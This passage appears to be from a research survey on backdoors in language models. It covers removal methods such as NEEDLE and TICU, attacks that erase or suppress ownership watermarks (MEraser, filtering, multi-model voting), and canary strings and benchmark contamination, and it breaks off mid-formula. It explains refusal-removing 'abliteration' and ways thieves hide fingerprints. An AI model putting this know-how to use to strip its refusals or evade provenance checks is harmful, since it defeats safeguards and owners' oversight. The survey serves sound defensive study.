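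In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues (2026) counted over 9,000 models on Hugging Face with "abliterated" in their names. The word means that somebody has removed the model's tendency to refuse requests. The technique relies on a finding that a behaviour can correspond to a direction in the model's activations, the long lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next. If no layer can write anything along that direction, the behaviour largely disappears.

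Kim and colleagues' method, NEEDLE, applies the same operation to a backdoor. The defender must know the trigger but doesn't need to train the model further. The defender runs the model on 100 ordinary prompts with and without the trigger, averages the activations over the responses in each case, and subtracts one average from the other. After a small correction, the difference gives a backdoor direction $b$ for each layer.

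Deleting $b$ alone does damage, because it overlaps with the directions that produce refusals. In a test on one backdoor, the share of harmful requests that the model answered harmfully rose by 14 points. Kim and colleagues therefore estimate four refusal directions from refused and answered requests, put them in a matrix $R$, and take the part of the backdoor direction that lies outside them, $u=(I-RR^{\top})b$. They then change each output matrix $W$ to

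$$W'=W-\frac{u\,(b^{\top}W)}{\lVert u\rVert^2}.$$

Because $b^{\top}u=\lVert u\rVert^2$, the new matrix satisfies $b^{\top}W'=0$, so the layer writes nothing along the backdoor direction. Because $R^{\top}u=0$, it also satisfies $R^{\top}W'=R^{\top}W$, so what the layer writes along the refusal directions is unchanged. Edits to early layers change the inputs of later ones, so the procedure works upwards from layer 12 to layer 34 and corrects the remaining drift at each step. With the whole procedure, harmful responses in that test rose by 5.8 points.

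Kim and colleagues tested NEEDLE on two models, Gemma and Qwen, each with about 4 billion weights. They used three payloads: an insult, a refusal of harmless requests, and a fake secret key inserted into code. They paired each payload with two kinds of trigger, for six attacks per model. The table shows averages over the six attacks, with Gemma first and Qwen second.

| Method | Attack success rate (%) | Capability lost (%) | Change in harmful responses (points) |
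|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 99.5 / 99.1 | – | – |
| Clean fine-tuning | 69.3 / 65.4 | −0.8 / −2.0 | +1.4 / −2.4 |
| Overwriting (trigger known) | 29.4 / 29.6 | −0.7 / −1.9 | +6.0 / +3.4 |
| CROW | 5.0 / 63.3 | 14.8 / 4.5 | +19.8 / +3.6 |
| BD-VAX | 37.6 / 27.8 | −1.6 / −3.9 | +6.5 / +1.4 |
| NEEDLE (trigger known) | 1.7 / 5.0 | 0.5 / 0.7 | +4.0 / −3.7 |

CROW fine-tunes the model so that activations change little in direction from one layer to the next. BD-VAX plants artificial backdoors in copies of the model, looks for the components that change, and suppresses those components in the suspect model. Neither method requires knowing the trigger. NEEDLE does, so the fairest comparison for it is overwriting, which fine-tunes the model on prompts that contain the known trigger but are paired with the correct answers.

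The average for overwriting combines very different results. Overwriting left a success rate of 1% or less on the insult and refusal attacks, and did better than NEEDLE on several of them. On the code attacks it left 84% to 92%, while NEEDLE left 0%. This is probably because the two methods used different prompts. The code backdoor responds only to programming requests. Kim and colleagues used programming prompts to compute NEEDLE's direction for the code attacks, but used the same 100 general-purpose prompts for overwriting in every attack. Overwriting with programming prompts might have closed much of the gap.

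NEEDLE's $u$ also shrinks as more of the backdoor direction lies in the span of the refusal directions, and if all of it lies there, the edit is impossible. Consistent with this, the refusal payload was the hardest to remove, with success rates of up to 15.5% remaining on Qwen. An attacker could presumably exploit this limitation, as could an owner who chose a refusal as the answer to a watermark query.

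Still, the single direction captured most of each backdoor. NEEDLE cut the insult attack's success rate from 100% to 0.5% on a 12-billion-parameter model, and to 5% and 2% on models whose backdoors came from training all the weights.

Directions are much less useful to a defender who doesn't know the trigger. Harabor and colleagues tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 models of up to 8 billion weights by steering, which means adding a fixed vector to the activations while the model runs. They built the vector from six general questions that Anthropic had earlier used to detect hidden bad behaviour. It worked no better than vectors in random directions, and no single vector disabled the backdoor across a whole model family without breaking the models. A vector built from the trigger worked better, but they note that a user wouldn't normally know the trigger.

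### Training the trigger to make no difference

A defender who has examples of the poisoned training data can try to reverse the training on them using gradient ascent, which changes the weights to increase the loss on triggered inputs paired with the attacker's answer. In *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal*, Chapagain, Hamdi and Filali Boubrahimi (2026) explain why this can move a backdoor instead of removing it.

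Suppose a backdoored classifier sorts news into four topics, and the trigger makes it give "World" a probability of 0.97 and each other topic 0.01. The gradient of the loss with respect to the score for "World" is $0.97-1=-0.03$, and for each of the others it is $+0.01$. A step of gradient ascent therefore lowers the score for "World" and raises the other three equally, whichever is correct. The trigger may then force a different wrong answer, which won't show up in the attack success rate because that rate counts only the original payload.

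Their alternative, TICU, trains the model to respond to an input in the same way with the trigger as without it. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{clean}}+\lambda_1\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}}+\lambda_2\mathcal{L}_{\text{rep}}+\lambda_3\lVert\theta-\theta_t\rVert^2.$$

The first term preserves accuracy on clean data. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}}$ measures how much the trigger changes the output probabilities, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{rep}}$ measures how much it changes the activations. The last term keeps the weights $\theta$ close to those of the backdoored model, $\theta_t$. The formula does not refer to the payload.

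Chapagain and colleagues tested TICU on text classification, in 45 combinations of five models, three datasets and three attacks. They compared it with gradient ascent, a stabilised version of gradient ascent, and a method that trains against unwanted outputs. Their main measure is the gap in accuracy on triggered inputs between the cleaned model and one trained from scratch on clean data. TICU had a smaller gap than the strongest of the three rivals in 30 of the 45 combinations. On a second measure, the share of inputs that the trigger still flips to the attacker's label, TICU was ahead in only 17, according to the published figures.

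The measures can disagree. On Llama-2, with film reviews and an unusual sentence structure as the trigger, 6% of negative reviews flipped to the attacker's "positive" label under the best rival method, against 20% under TICU. But the rival's accuracy on triggered reviews fell to 67%, while TICU scored 79%, almost the same as the model trained from scratch. The rival avoided the attacker's label but made other mistakes instead. Some of the 30 wins are also nearly worthless. On Mistral, with news topics and the same kind of trigger, both methods failed, with a gap of 31.7 points for TICU and 32.6 for its rival.

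TICU also assumes that the defender has an estimate of the trigger, which most downstream defenders don't. In the experiments, Chapagain and colleagues estimated the trigger from suspicious examples that a clustering program found in the training set. Someone who downloads only the weights would have to get the trigger another way.

### Why reported success can mislead

All these results come from backdoors that researchers planted to remove them. In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences. Over 73% used MNIST or CIFAR-10, two collections of very small images, while about 20% used the much harder ImageNet. Most tested simple visible patches as triggers. Almost none tested an attacker who knows about the defence and adapts to it, or reported how much time and memory the defence needs. When Abad and colleagues re-ran selected defences on harder data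 and stealthier attacks, the defences performed substantially worse. Their review covers mainly image classifiers, but the language-model tests above have a similar weakness, since they mostly use short fixed triggers and no adaptive attacker.

Accuracy figures can also mislead, because papers usually report how much accuracy a backdoored model loses during cleaning and attribute that loss to removing the backdoor. In *TARE*, Xu, Xu and Zhu argue for running the same defence on a twin model, trained with the same recipe and random seed but practically no poisoned examples. Seven of the eight defences they tested on BadNets lowered the twin's accuracy by between 0.13 and 5.70 points, and the eighth ruined it. A defence called SAU lowered accuracy by 1.4 points on the backdoored model but 2.7 on the twin, so the loss can't simply be the result of removing a backdoor.

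The twin matters in practice because most models that a cautious user cleans are probably innocent. If a fraction $p$ of them have a backdoor, the expected cost is

$$(1-p)\,c_{\text{twin}}+p\,c_{\text{backdoored}}.$$

Of the seven methods, I-BAU causes the largest loss, at 5.70 points on clean models and 3.85 points on backdoored ones. If one model in a hundred is backdoored, the expected loss is 5.68 points per model, almost all of it from models that needed no cleaning.

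A twin can also expose a false gain. Three of the sixteen attacks in BackdoorBench, a widely used test suite, came with a setting that left the backdoored models under-trained, so fine-tuning appeared to improve them while removing the backdoor. When Xu, Xu and Zhu changed that setting for one of these attacks, an average gain of 1.84 points on the twins became a loss of 0.78.

Language-model studies have a similar problem. Harabor and colleagues found that multiple-choice tests can miss the damage that steering does to a model's written answers. Lin and colleagues used a multiple-choice test to measure general ability after Locphylax. Kim and colleagues added tests of mathematics, instruction-following and code, which makes their figures for lost capability more convincing.

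Finally, a defence can achieve a low attack success rate by suppressing a backdoor without removing it. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that most of the methods it examined for making models forget hazardous knowledge appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. The same could be true of some backdoor defences. NEEDLE leaves the first eleven layers unchanged, so the model may still recognise the trigger there. Kim and colleagues leave to future work the question of whether a model relearns the backdoor after further training.

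### Which methods should also hit watermarks

Payload-blind methods weaken or delete links between triggers and answers without testing whether the answer is harmful. It is reasonable to infer that they also damage watermarks, although they were not designed to and the experiments above do not test this. *MEraser* damages watermarks on purpose. A payload-directed method should mostly spare a watermark, unless its retraining changes the weights enough to erase it by accident.

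The inference is strongest for methods that don't need to know the trigger. NEEDLE and TICU can remove only a trigger that the defender has found, so an owner who has planted thousands of separate question-and-answer pairs can lose a few and still identify the model. Locphylax doesn't require the defender to find the trigger, but Lin and colleagues tested it on triggers that work inside any prompt, and memorised pairs may be harder to overwrite.

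| What it targets | Method | What it does to the model | What the defender must have |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful payloads | BEEAR | Retrains it to answer safely under shifts that bring out unwanted answers | A description of unwanted and safe answers |
| Any trigger-and-answer link | Clean fine-tuning | Moves the weights a little, without a specific aim | Clean data |
| Any trigger-and-answer link | Fine-pruning | Deletes neurons that stay quiet on clean inputs | Clean data |
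| Any trigger-and-answer link | Fine-Mixing | Replaces some weights with clean ones | A clean original and clean data |
| Any trigger-and-answer link | Neural Cleanse | Retrains it against a reconstructed trigger | Clean data and a short list of possible outputs |
| Any trigger-and-answer link | CROW | Evens out the activations from layer to layer | Clean data |
| Any trigger-and-answer link | BD-VAX | Suppresses components that artificial backdoors use | Clean data |
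| Any trigger-and-answer link | Locphylax | Overwrites unknown backdoors with known ones, then corrects them all | Clean data from the task |
| Any trigger-and-answer link, though it partly protects refusals | NEEDLE | Deletes one direction from each edited layer | The trigger, and both harmful and ordinary prompts |
| Any trigger-and-answer link | TICU | Retrains it to respond alike with and without the trigger | The trigger, or the poisoned data to estimate it from, and clean data |

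## Whether ownership watermarks survive removal

Adi and colleagues tested their image watermark mostly against fine-tuning, and it survived. Other researchers then tried to remove such marks, first from image classifiers and later from language models, and most of the marks they attacked failed. Some attacks erased the mark from the weights. Others only kept it from showing, which leaves the owner more ways to prove a theft than if the mark were erased.

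### Copying an image classifier without its mark

*On the Robustness of the Backdoor-based Watermarking in Deep Neural Networks* (Shafieinejad, Wang and colleagues, 2019) describes two attacks. One copies the marked model using only public access to it. The attacker sends the model ordinary images, collects the labels it returns, and trains a new network on both. None of those images contains the secret trigger, so the new network is never trained on a planted label.

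In the other attack, the thief has the model's weights. The thief trains the marked model with a strong penalty on large weights, which discourages overfitting but also lowers accuracy somewhat, then fine-tunes it to recover the accuracy. The marked model again supplies the labels. Shafieinejad and colleagues tried both attacks on small images with three kinds of mark: a word printed on the picture, a fixed pattern of noise, and Adi and colleagues' abstract images. They reported full removal, meaning the new model gave the planted labels no more often than chance.

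They also presented the result as a refutation of Adi and colleagues' claim that the mark is persistent. The copying attack refutes only one version of that claim. The formal definition of persistency limits the remover's time, and it allows for copying, which takes about as long as training a model from scratch. But Adi and colleagues had also suggested limiting the remover's data instead, and the copying attack is a counterexample to that version. The thief has no correct labels and gets them from the marked model, which a model with random weights could not provide. The attack on the weights is much faster, so it threatens the time-based version too.

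In these experiments the thief had as many images as the owner. Liu, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Removing Backdoor-Based Watermarks in Neural Networks with Limited Data*, objected that somebody with that much data could train their own model. Their method, WILD, uses 10% to 40% of the training data. A printed word or sticker used as a watermark covers part of the picture, so WILD blots out random rectangles in clean images and trains the model to still classify them correctly, while keeping its internal features close to those for the whole image.

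With 20% of the CIFAR-10 training data, one version of WILD cut the verification rate of a sticker-like mark from 99% to 8%, while accuracy fell from 91.3% to 89.8%. Marks made of unrelated images were harder to remove, probably because nothing in them is covered up, and 16 of the 100 trigger images still got the planted label. That result is not much use to the owner, because the planted label was one of ten classes, and if an unmarked model had an independent one-in-ten chance on each image, it would reach 16 or more about 4% of the time. With only 10% of the training data, the same version of WILD was less effective, and the sticker-like mark still worked on 48% of its triggers.

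### Tying the mark to the main task

Jia, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2020), in *Entangled Watermarks as a Defense against Model Extraction*, argued that these marks are easy to lose because the network learns them separately from its main task. They illustrate this with a simple model that takes two numbers between 0 and 1 and answers "yes" if they add up to more than 1. The owner plants an extra rule that the answer is always "yes" if the second number is −1.

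On ordinary inputs, the marked model computes the score $x_1+x_2-1$ and answers "yes" when the score is positive. A thief who copies its answers on ordinary inputs gets a model with nearly the same score, $0.96x_1+1.08x_2-1$. But the part of the copy that handles $x_2$ outputs zero when $x_2$ is negative. When $x_2=-1$, the score is $0.96x_1-1$, which is never above −0.04, so the copy answers "no" and the mark is lost even though the thief did nothing to remove it.

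Real networks behave in a similar way. In a small digit classifier, Jia and colleagues found that marked images activated different neurons from ordinary ones, and fewer of them. Their remedy is to make the network represent both kinds of image alike. They measure the mixing of two groups of internal representations with the *soft nearest neighbour loss*:

$$\text{SNNL}=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\sum_{j\neq i,\;y_j=y_i}e^{-\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert^2/T}}{\sum_{k\neq i}e^{-\lVert x_i-x_k\rVert^2/T}}$$

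Here $x_i$ is the representation of image $i$, $y_i$ is its group (marked, or ordinary images of the class that the mark imitates), and $T$ sets how close two points must be to count as neighbours. The fraction is roughly the share of a point's neighbours that belong to its own group. If the groups form separate clumps, the fraction is close to 1 and the loss close to 0. If two equal groups are thoroughly mixed, the fraction is about one half and the loss about 0.69. On the batches that contain marked images, training then minimises

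$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}-\kappa\sum_{l}\text{SNNL}^{(l)},$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}$ is the usual classification loss, $l$ runs over the layers, and $\kappa$ sets the strength of the effect. The minus sign rewards mixing.

Entangling a watermark with an ordinary class makes it harder to remove because the two share neurons. A mark with its own neurons is easy to prune, since those neurons are mostly inactive on ordinary images and the thief loses no accuracy by removing them. Shared neurons are active on ordinary images, so pruning reaches them only after it has damaged much of the classifier. In Jia and colleagues' tests, pruning that pushed the verification rate below 20% also lowered accuracy by more than 40 points. Copying the model is also less effective at removing an entangled mark, because ordinary queries activate the shared features and the copy learns them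 too. On handwritten digits, 66% of the entangled marks carried over to a copy, compared with 0.3% of ordinary marks.

Entanglement helps less on harder tasks. On CIFAR-10, only 19% of entangled marks carried over, against 8% of ordinary ones, and even the original model gave the planted answer on 26% of triggers. Jia and colleagues consider 19% sufficient because it lets the owner claim ownership with 95% confidence in under 100 queries, but that standard allows a false accusation in one case out of twenty.

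Entanglement also resisted fine-pruning and Neural Cleanse. An attacker could presumably entangle a harmful payload in the same way.

### Eleven schemes against the same attacks

Most of these studies tested a few marks against a few attacks. In *SoK: How Robust is Image Classification Deep Neural Network Watermarking?*, Lukas, Jiang and colleagues (2021) tested eleven schemes, including Adi and colleagues' scheme and the entangled watermarks, against the same set of attacks. They used CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a much larger collection with a thousand classes. An attack succeeded if it pushed verification below a threshold that unmarked models would pass about 5% of the time and lowered accuracy by no more than five points. Attacker and defender could each choose their best settings.

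Every watermarking scheme failed against at least one attack. No single attack removed every watermark on ImageNet, but combining transfer learning with a method that makes the training labels less certain removed them all on both datasets. Transfer learning here means taking a public network trained on other images and training it on the watermarked model's outputs.

On ImageNet, removing the entangled watermarks lowered accuracy by about three points, compared with at most two for the other schemes. On CIFAR-10, removal lowered accuracy by less than one point for every scheme. Lukas and colleagues suspect that the entangled watermark sits in the low-level features that a network detects in its early layers. A copy built on early layers from a third party's model doesn't have to learn those features. Jia and colleagues had also tested transfer learning, but in the other direction. They retrained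 a stolen copy, which kept its early layers, to recognise a different set of traffic signs, and the watermark survived.

Computing costs would not have discouraged a thief. Lukas and colleagues estimated that training an ImageNet classifier from scratch would cost $43 and the transfer-learning attack about $10. The thief mainly avoids labelling images, but still needs about 500,000 suitable unlabelled ones.

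Given these results, owners have more reason to worry about thieves than about customers who clean a model for safety. The strongest attacks involved training a new model on the old one's answers, which is a laborious way to make a model safe. Neural Cleanse, which a cautious customer might well use, often weakened the watermarks without removing them.

### Erasing marks from language models

Copying is far more expensive with a language model, so a thief has more reason to edit the weights. *MEraser*, published in June 2025, edits them using 300 mismatched question-answer pairs, then repairs the model using 600 correctly matched pairs. The thief doesn't need to know the trigger, the secret answer or which layers hold the watermark.

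*MEraser* adapts SEAM, a method for removing malicious backdoors that retrains a model on random data until it forgets both the backdoor and its task, then restores the task with clean data. Language models recover badly from forgetting that much, so *MEraser* uses a milder disruption, training on sensible questions and answers that are wrongly paired. A typical watermark is a handful of memorised pairs to which the model has overfitted, and training on mismatched pairs can break these links before it ruins the model's general ability.

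The tests covered three watermarks on three models, Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and AmberChat-7B. Instructional Fingerprinting uses gibberish triggers that share a single answer, Chain & Hash uses a different answer for each question, and UTF builds its triggers from word fragments that the model rarely saw in training. In all nine combinations, the verification rate fell from 100% to 0% after the mismatched examples and stayed at 0% after the repair.

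After the repair, models marked with Instructional Fingerprinting still had higher *perplexity* than before the erasure, meaning they gave less probability to real text. Llama-2's perplexity rose from 4.8 to 17.3 during the erasure and came back down only to 7.3. Mistral ended at 6.9, up from 4.1, and AmberChat at 9.1, up from 4.3. Another comparison in the paper gives 4.7 for the cleaned Llama-2 model, so the size of the damage is uncertain. Scores on standard language tests fell only slightly. With the other two watermarks, the cleaned models had lower perplexity than the marked ones, probably because planting the marks had overfitted the models.

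The thief may not have to repeat the training for each model. The team also trained an unmarked model on the mismatched pairs, saved the resulting weight changes as a small add-on file, and merged that file into marked models. This lowered the verification rate to 0% in most cases, although the rate for UTF was still 37.5% in one case.

### Survival depends on the treatment

For comparison, the researchers also gave the marked Llama-2 models several milder treatments. The table shows the verification rate after each.

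| Treatment of Llama-2-7B | Instructional Fingerprinting | UTF | Chain & Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on 300 ordinary examples | 100% | 75% | 0% |
| Fine-tuning on 6,000 ordinary examples | 100% | 3% | 0% |
| Pruning, four methods | 50–100% | 0–81% | 30–70% |
| Equal merge with a mathematics model | 0% | 0% | 80% |
| MEraser | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Instructional Fingerprinting was unaffected by fine-tuning but disappeared in a merge, while Chain & Hash survived the merge but not fine-tuning. A company that tested only one of these removal methods would have chosen the watermark that the other method removes. The mismatched examples were unnecessary against Chain & Hash on this model, since 300 ordinary examples worked as well.

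According to *MEraser*, Instructional Fingerprinting and UTF resist fine-tuning because many triggers share one answer, whereas each Chain & Hash pair depends on a narrow link that new training soon overwrites. This explanation could be right, but the schemes also differ in their triggers and training methods, and it doesn't explain why their ranking reverses when models are merged.

The results also don't hold for every model. In *Inhibitory Attacks on Backdoor-based Fingerprinting for Large Language Models*, Fu, Peng and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned marked versions of Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B on 52,000 ordinary examples. Every mark survived, including those of Chain & Hash, which fine-tuning on 300 examples had erased from Llama-2. Instructional Fingerprinting survived an equal merge on Mistral but not on Qwen. The two teams used different models, merged them with different partners and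 may have planted the marks differently, so the cause of the disagreement is unclear. They agree on MEraser, which left at most one mark in ten when Fu and colleagues ran it.

The usual test of robustness is fine-tuning on ordinary data. It shows whether a mark will survive a customer who isn't trying to remove it, which an owner who licenses a model needs to know. A mark that fails this test is weak, but passing reveals little about whether it would survive deliberate removal. Ordinary examples weaken a planted link only by accident, whereas a remover picks examples that push against it. Instructional Fingerprinting withstood fine-tuning on 6,000 ordinary examples but fell to 300 mismatched ones.

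Fu and colleagues found that MEraser needed different training settings for each watermarking scheme, which creates a difficulty for the thief that these tables don't show. A thief who doesn't know the scheme has to guess the settings and can't check whether they worked, because only the owner knows the trigger. Training harder to be safe would do more damage to the model.

A downstream defender who ran MEraser would probably erase the owner's mark. *MEraser* does not test whether the procedure would also remove a malicious backdoor.

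### Keeping the mark from showing

A thief who offers a stolen model only through an online service can leave the watermark in place and just stop the secret answer from reaching the owner. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, published in September 2025, studies this suppression. Its team includes several designers of Perinucleus marks, which are sensible but uncommon answers that an owner can plant by the thousand.

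Nasery and colleagues assume that the thief has the weights and knows how the scheme works, but not which secret queries the owner chose. They also assume that the thief has no other model of equal quality, since otherwise there would be little point in stealing this one. The attacks exploit four weaknesses:

- **Exact answers.** Most owners look for a fixed word or phrase. The thief can interfere with the model's likeliest words at the start of each reply, so that the phrase doesn't appear.
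- **Overconfidence.** Marked models are unusually sure of a memorised answer. The thief can use this to interfere only with suspicious replies and leave the others alone.
- **Unnatural queries.** A small language model can recognise gibberish triggers, and the service can refuse to answer them.
- **Leaking patterns.** If all the marked replies share a statistical pattern, traces of it turn up in ordinary replies, where the thief can learn it.

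Overconfidence is hard to avoid. An owner could train the marks less intensively, but Nasery and colleagues found in earlier work that later fine-tuning erases less confident marks more easily. A mark weak enough to escape a thief's notice may therefore be erased when an ordinary customer fine-tunes the model.

Filtering out gibberish queries to a language model does little harm to normal use, because almost no genuine user types them. Jia and colleagues had tried a similar filter on their entangled image watermarks. It caught over 99% of the trigger images, but it also rejected so many ordinary images that accuracy fell by seven points.

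The abstract says that the attacks bypass authentication "completely for ten recently proposed fingerprinting schemes". The paper's own summary of results gives 100% for eight of the ten, 94% for EditMF and 65% for DSWatermark. Some of the 100% figures also depend on the strictest way of comparing answers. More lenient checks, one of which also rewords the question, help the owner:

| Scheme | Weakness used | Failed checks, summary figure | Failed checks, more lenient test |
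|---|---|---|---|
| Instructional Fingerprinting | Exact answers, overconfidence | 100% | 100% |
| Perinucleus | Exact answers, overconfidence | 100% | 100% |
| ImF (natural questions with unlikely but related answers) | Exact answers, overconfidence | 100% | 100% |
| Chain & Hash | Exact answers, overconfidence | 100% | 95% |
| FPEdit (short phrases edited into the weights) | Exact answers | 100% | About 90% |
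| EditMF (invented facts about novels) | Exact answers | 94% | About 95% on Qwen, 70% on Llama |
| MergePrint, RoFL and ProFLingo | Unnatural queries | 100% | – |
| DSWatermark (a statistical pattern in replies on one subject) | Leaking patterns | 65% | – |

RoFL and ProFLingo are intrinsic fingerprints, so a thief has nothing planted to remove, yet suppression defeats them easily.

The attacks usually lowered the model's average score on four standard tests by less than 10% of its original value, and often by less than 5%.

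### How many failures the owner can afford

These percentages count individual queries, whereas an owner decides on the basis of many. The difference is large. DSWatermark trains a model to write with a hidden statistical pattern whenever the subject is, for example, health. After the attack, 35% of the owner's queries still revealed the pattern at a level that unmarked text would reach 1% of the time. Suppose the owner sends ten queries and claims the model if at least two reveal the pattern. If the queries are independent, the stolen model passes with probability

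$$1-0.65^{10}-10(0.35)(0.65)^{9}\approx 0.91,$$

and an unrelated model passes with probability

$$1-0.99^{10}-10(0.01)(0.99)^{9}\approx 0.004.$$

An attack that defeats 65% of queries may still leave the owner with a good case. Nasery and colleagues briefly make the same point and consider the approach promising, but they warn that repeated questions on one subject could reveal that subject to the thief, who could then block it.

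About six of the 128 Chain & Hash marks in that experiment still worked despite the 95% failure rate, which can be enough to support an ownership claim. Chain & Hash has a false-match rate of at most one in a thousand, so the chance of six or more accidental matches in 128 queries is at most about five in a billion. The lenient check would make accidental matches more likely, but even at a rate of one in a hundred, the chance is only about one in 500. An owner with many marks who is willing to use them all can therefore still support a claim when most of them fail. That doesn't help with Instructional Fingerprinting or Perinucleus, where none of the tested marks survived.

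Suppression, unlike removal, works only while the model runs with the thief's extra software, so an owner who obtains the weights, perhaps through a court, can still verify the watermark. A thief who wanted to publish the weights, as happened with the leaked Mistral model, would have to erase the mark, because other people could run the model without that software.

A downstream defender faces the same limit. Blocking overconfident answers might stop some malicious payloads, but the backdoor would remain in the weights and in any copy of them.

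### Several models answering together

Fu and colleagues consider a thief who has more than one good model. Their attacks combine three models to answer each question, exploiting the fact that only the marked model would give its secret answer. One version works word by word and favours words to which at least two of the models assign high probability. The other collects a full reply from each model, scores each reply by its perplexity under the other models, and returns the one with the best score. In 2018, *Have You Stolen My Model?* suggested a similar vote among stolen image classifiers.

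Fu and colleagues tested Instructional Fingerprinting, Chain & Hash and ImF on six models, with ten marks in each. The word-by-word version of the attack suppressed every mark. The version that chooses among full replies suppressed 98% of the Instructional Fingerprinting marks and all the Chain & Hash marks, but only 78% of the ImF marks, whose answers look more natural. On Llama-2-7B, half of the ImF marks survived this version, so an owner who required two matches out of ten would still have identified the model.

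The three models together performed at least as well as the main model alone, with one slight exception. But they were all of similar size, between 7 and 8 billion weights. Someone who stole a model much better than anything else available would have to combine it with weaker models, which might make its answers worse. The attack therefore seems least useful for the most valuable models. It also suits a thief more than a defender, because running three models for every answer takes much more computation than cleaning one.

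The same researchers often design watermarks and break them. Several members of Fu's team had helped create ImF and EditMF, and two of the researchers behind *MEraser* later co-wrote *CTCC*, whose contradiction trigger addresses some of the earlier criticisms. Fu and colleagues also tested *CTCC*. With a marked Llama-2-7B as the main model, both versions of their attack suppressed the watermark on every query. The trigger was harder to spot, but it still produced a reply that only the marked model would give.

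## Whether canaries survive backdoor removal

A model's owner can plant a watermark and test it before release, but a benchmark's creator can only put a canary string or a canary backdoor in the published files and check later whether a model has learned it. (A benchmark is a standard test for AI models.) Developers also use a third kind of canary, invented secrets that they put in their own training data to measure how much private information a model memorises. Backdoor removal would affect the three kinds of canary differently.

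### BIG-bench's string and its record

BIG-bench, a large collection of tasks for language models, introduced the canary string in 2022 and used one hexadecimal string for all its task files. Other benchmarks copied the idea, and many included BIG-bench's string in their own so that a filter for the original would catch them too, according to *Reasons to care about Canary Strings*.

The scheme works only if developers choose to filter. That post lists five models that have reproduced the string: GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. A model can't produce a long random string by chance, so each must have trained on a document that contained it.

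A model can reproduce a benchmark's canary string without having trained on the test, because the string also appears in blog posts about AI evaluation and inside the strings of other benchmarks. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* nevertheless infers from Gemini's ability to reproduce the string that Google "likely trained on a broad set of benchmark data". According to *gemini 3 pro is a vast intelligence with no spine*, Dave Orr has confirmed that Google searches its training data for the contents of tests and not for the string. Under that policy, Gemini could learn the string from a forum thread without training on any test questions.

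People disagree about whether the policy is a good one. In a reply to *Reasons to care about Canary Strings*, a commenter with direct knowledge of Gemini argues that Google's filter is stronger than filtering by canary string because it catches a test question whether or not the string appears with it, though the commenter would use both. The post argues that a filter like Google's misses any benchmark that Google didn't think to exclude.

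It is harder to explain why Claude Opus 4.5 reproduces BIG-bench's canary string. Anthropic reports in the model's system card that it dropped documents containing the string, along with documents that closely matched the text of a test, but does not explain there how the model can still reproduce it.

### Better evidence than the string

Recall of the test itself is much stronger evidence. jmason.ie's *Canary Contamination in GPT-4* (2024) relays a check of 19 tasks in which the base version of GPT-4 perfectly recalled large portions of the code for four of them.

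*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) measures this. The researchers gave four public base models a few solved examples and one test question, then let them keep writing after they had answered. They counted another test item as leaked only if the model wrote out the complete question, its options or context, and the reference answer, none of which was in the input. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base leaked 96% of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and in one case reproduced a typo from the original. On Big-Bench-Hard, a difficult subset of BIG-bench, the four models leaked between 0.7% and 3.9% of the items.

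A developer can also train on test questions without the model seeing a canary string. Anthropic found that reworded questions from AIME, a mathematics competition, had passed through all its filters. On one of them, Claude Opus 4.5 made a small mistake and reached the fraction 27903/32768. The question asked for the sum of the numerator and denominator, which would have been 60,671, but the model wrote 237, the correct answer to the original problem. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) make the general point that the usual text-matching filters miss reworded duplicates.

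Some newer benchmarks are designed to get more information from the canary string. *AgentFairBench* (2026) has the same 28-character string in its public repository and its unpublished questions, so a model that reproduces it may have trained only on the repository. If the model's developers never had access to the repository, the string would indicate that the unpublished questions had leaked, but that lack of access is hard to establish when the repository is public. A separate string for the unpublished questions would have avoided this problem.

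There is no particular reason to expect backdoor removal to erase a canary string, because no trigger elicits it. Heavy retraining might erase it by accident. A developer could also hide the string without changing the weights, because it is publicly known and a filter to block it is easy to write. *AgentFairBench* also looks for near matches, which would catch a model that changes a character or two but not one that refuses to answer. Little evidence would be lost if the string were erased or hidden, because it was only a weak sign of training on the test.

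### Canaries that measure memorised secrets

A developer who wants to know whether a model will leak private data can insert invented records with known secrets and try to extract them after training. In Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026), in *Unmasking the Secret Code*, the records are emails that end with a four-digit code. The researchers, who work at OpenAI, don't rely only on whether the model writes out the code. They also rank all 10,000 possible codes by how probable the model finds them, and calculate the *exposure* of the true one:

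$$\text{exposure}=\log_2 10{,}000-\log_2 r,$$

where $r$ is the true code's rank. A code in first place has an exposure of 13.3, one in 100th place 6.6, and one in 5,000th place only 1. The measure can therefore pick up a partial memory that the model's replies wouldn't reveal.

The result depends heavily on how the auditor sets up the test. The model has to memorise the code only if the training input hides it. If the email in the input already shows the code, the model learns to copy it and can't recall it later, even after many repetitions. The other canaries in the data also affect the result. In Qwen3-1.7B, exposure was clearly raised for codes that appeared twice in training when the data also held canaries repeated up to 64 times, but it stayed at the baseline when every canary appeared only twice. Schwarzschild and colleagues found that a canary seen late in training can be memorised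 more strongly than one seen more often but earlier.

These canaries are evidence of the risk a training process creates for real records. A canary that links an email to a code resembles the memorised pairs in an ownership watermark, so a removal method that breaks such pairs could plausibly lower the canary's exposure. Nobody seems to have measured this. Lower exposure would correctly indicate that real secrets are safer if the method weakened all memorised text equally, but it would make the model look safer than it is if the method weakened only the canaries, which are artificial and often repeated. Auditors should therefore run the test on the cleaned model and also check some real training passages.

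Other privacy canaries never enter the weights. Choi, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *ContextLeak*, audit systems that put private examples in a model's prompt. They insert a canary with probability one half and see whether an auditor can tell from the output that it is there. If the auditor spots the canary in a share TPR of the runs that contain it and raises a false alarm in a share FPR of the others, the estimated lower bound on the privacy loss $\varepsilon$ is

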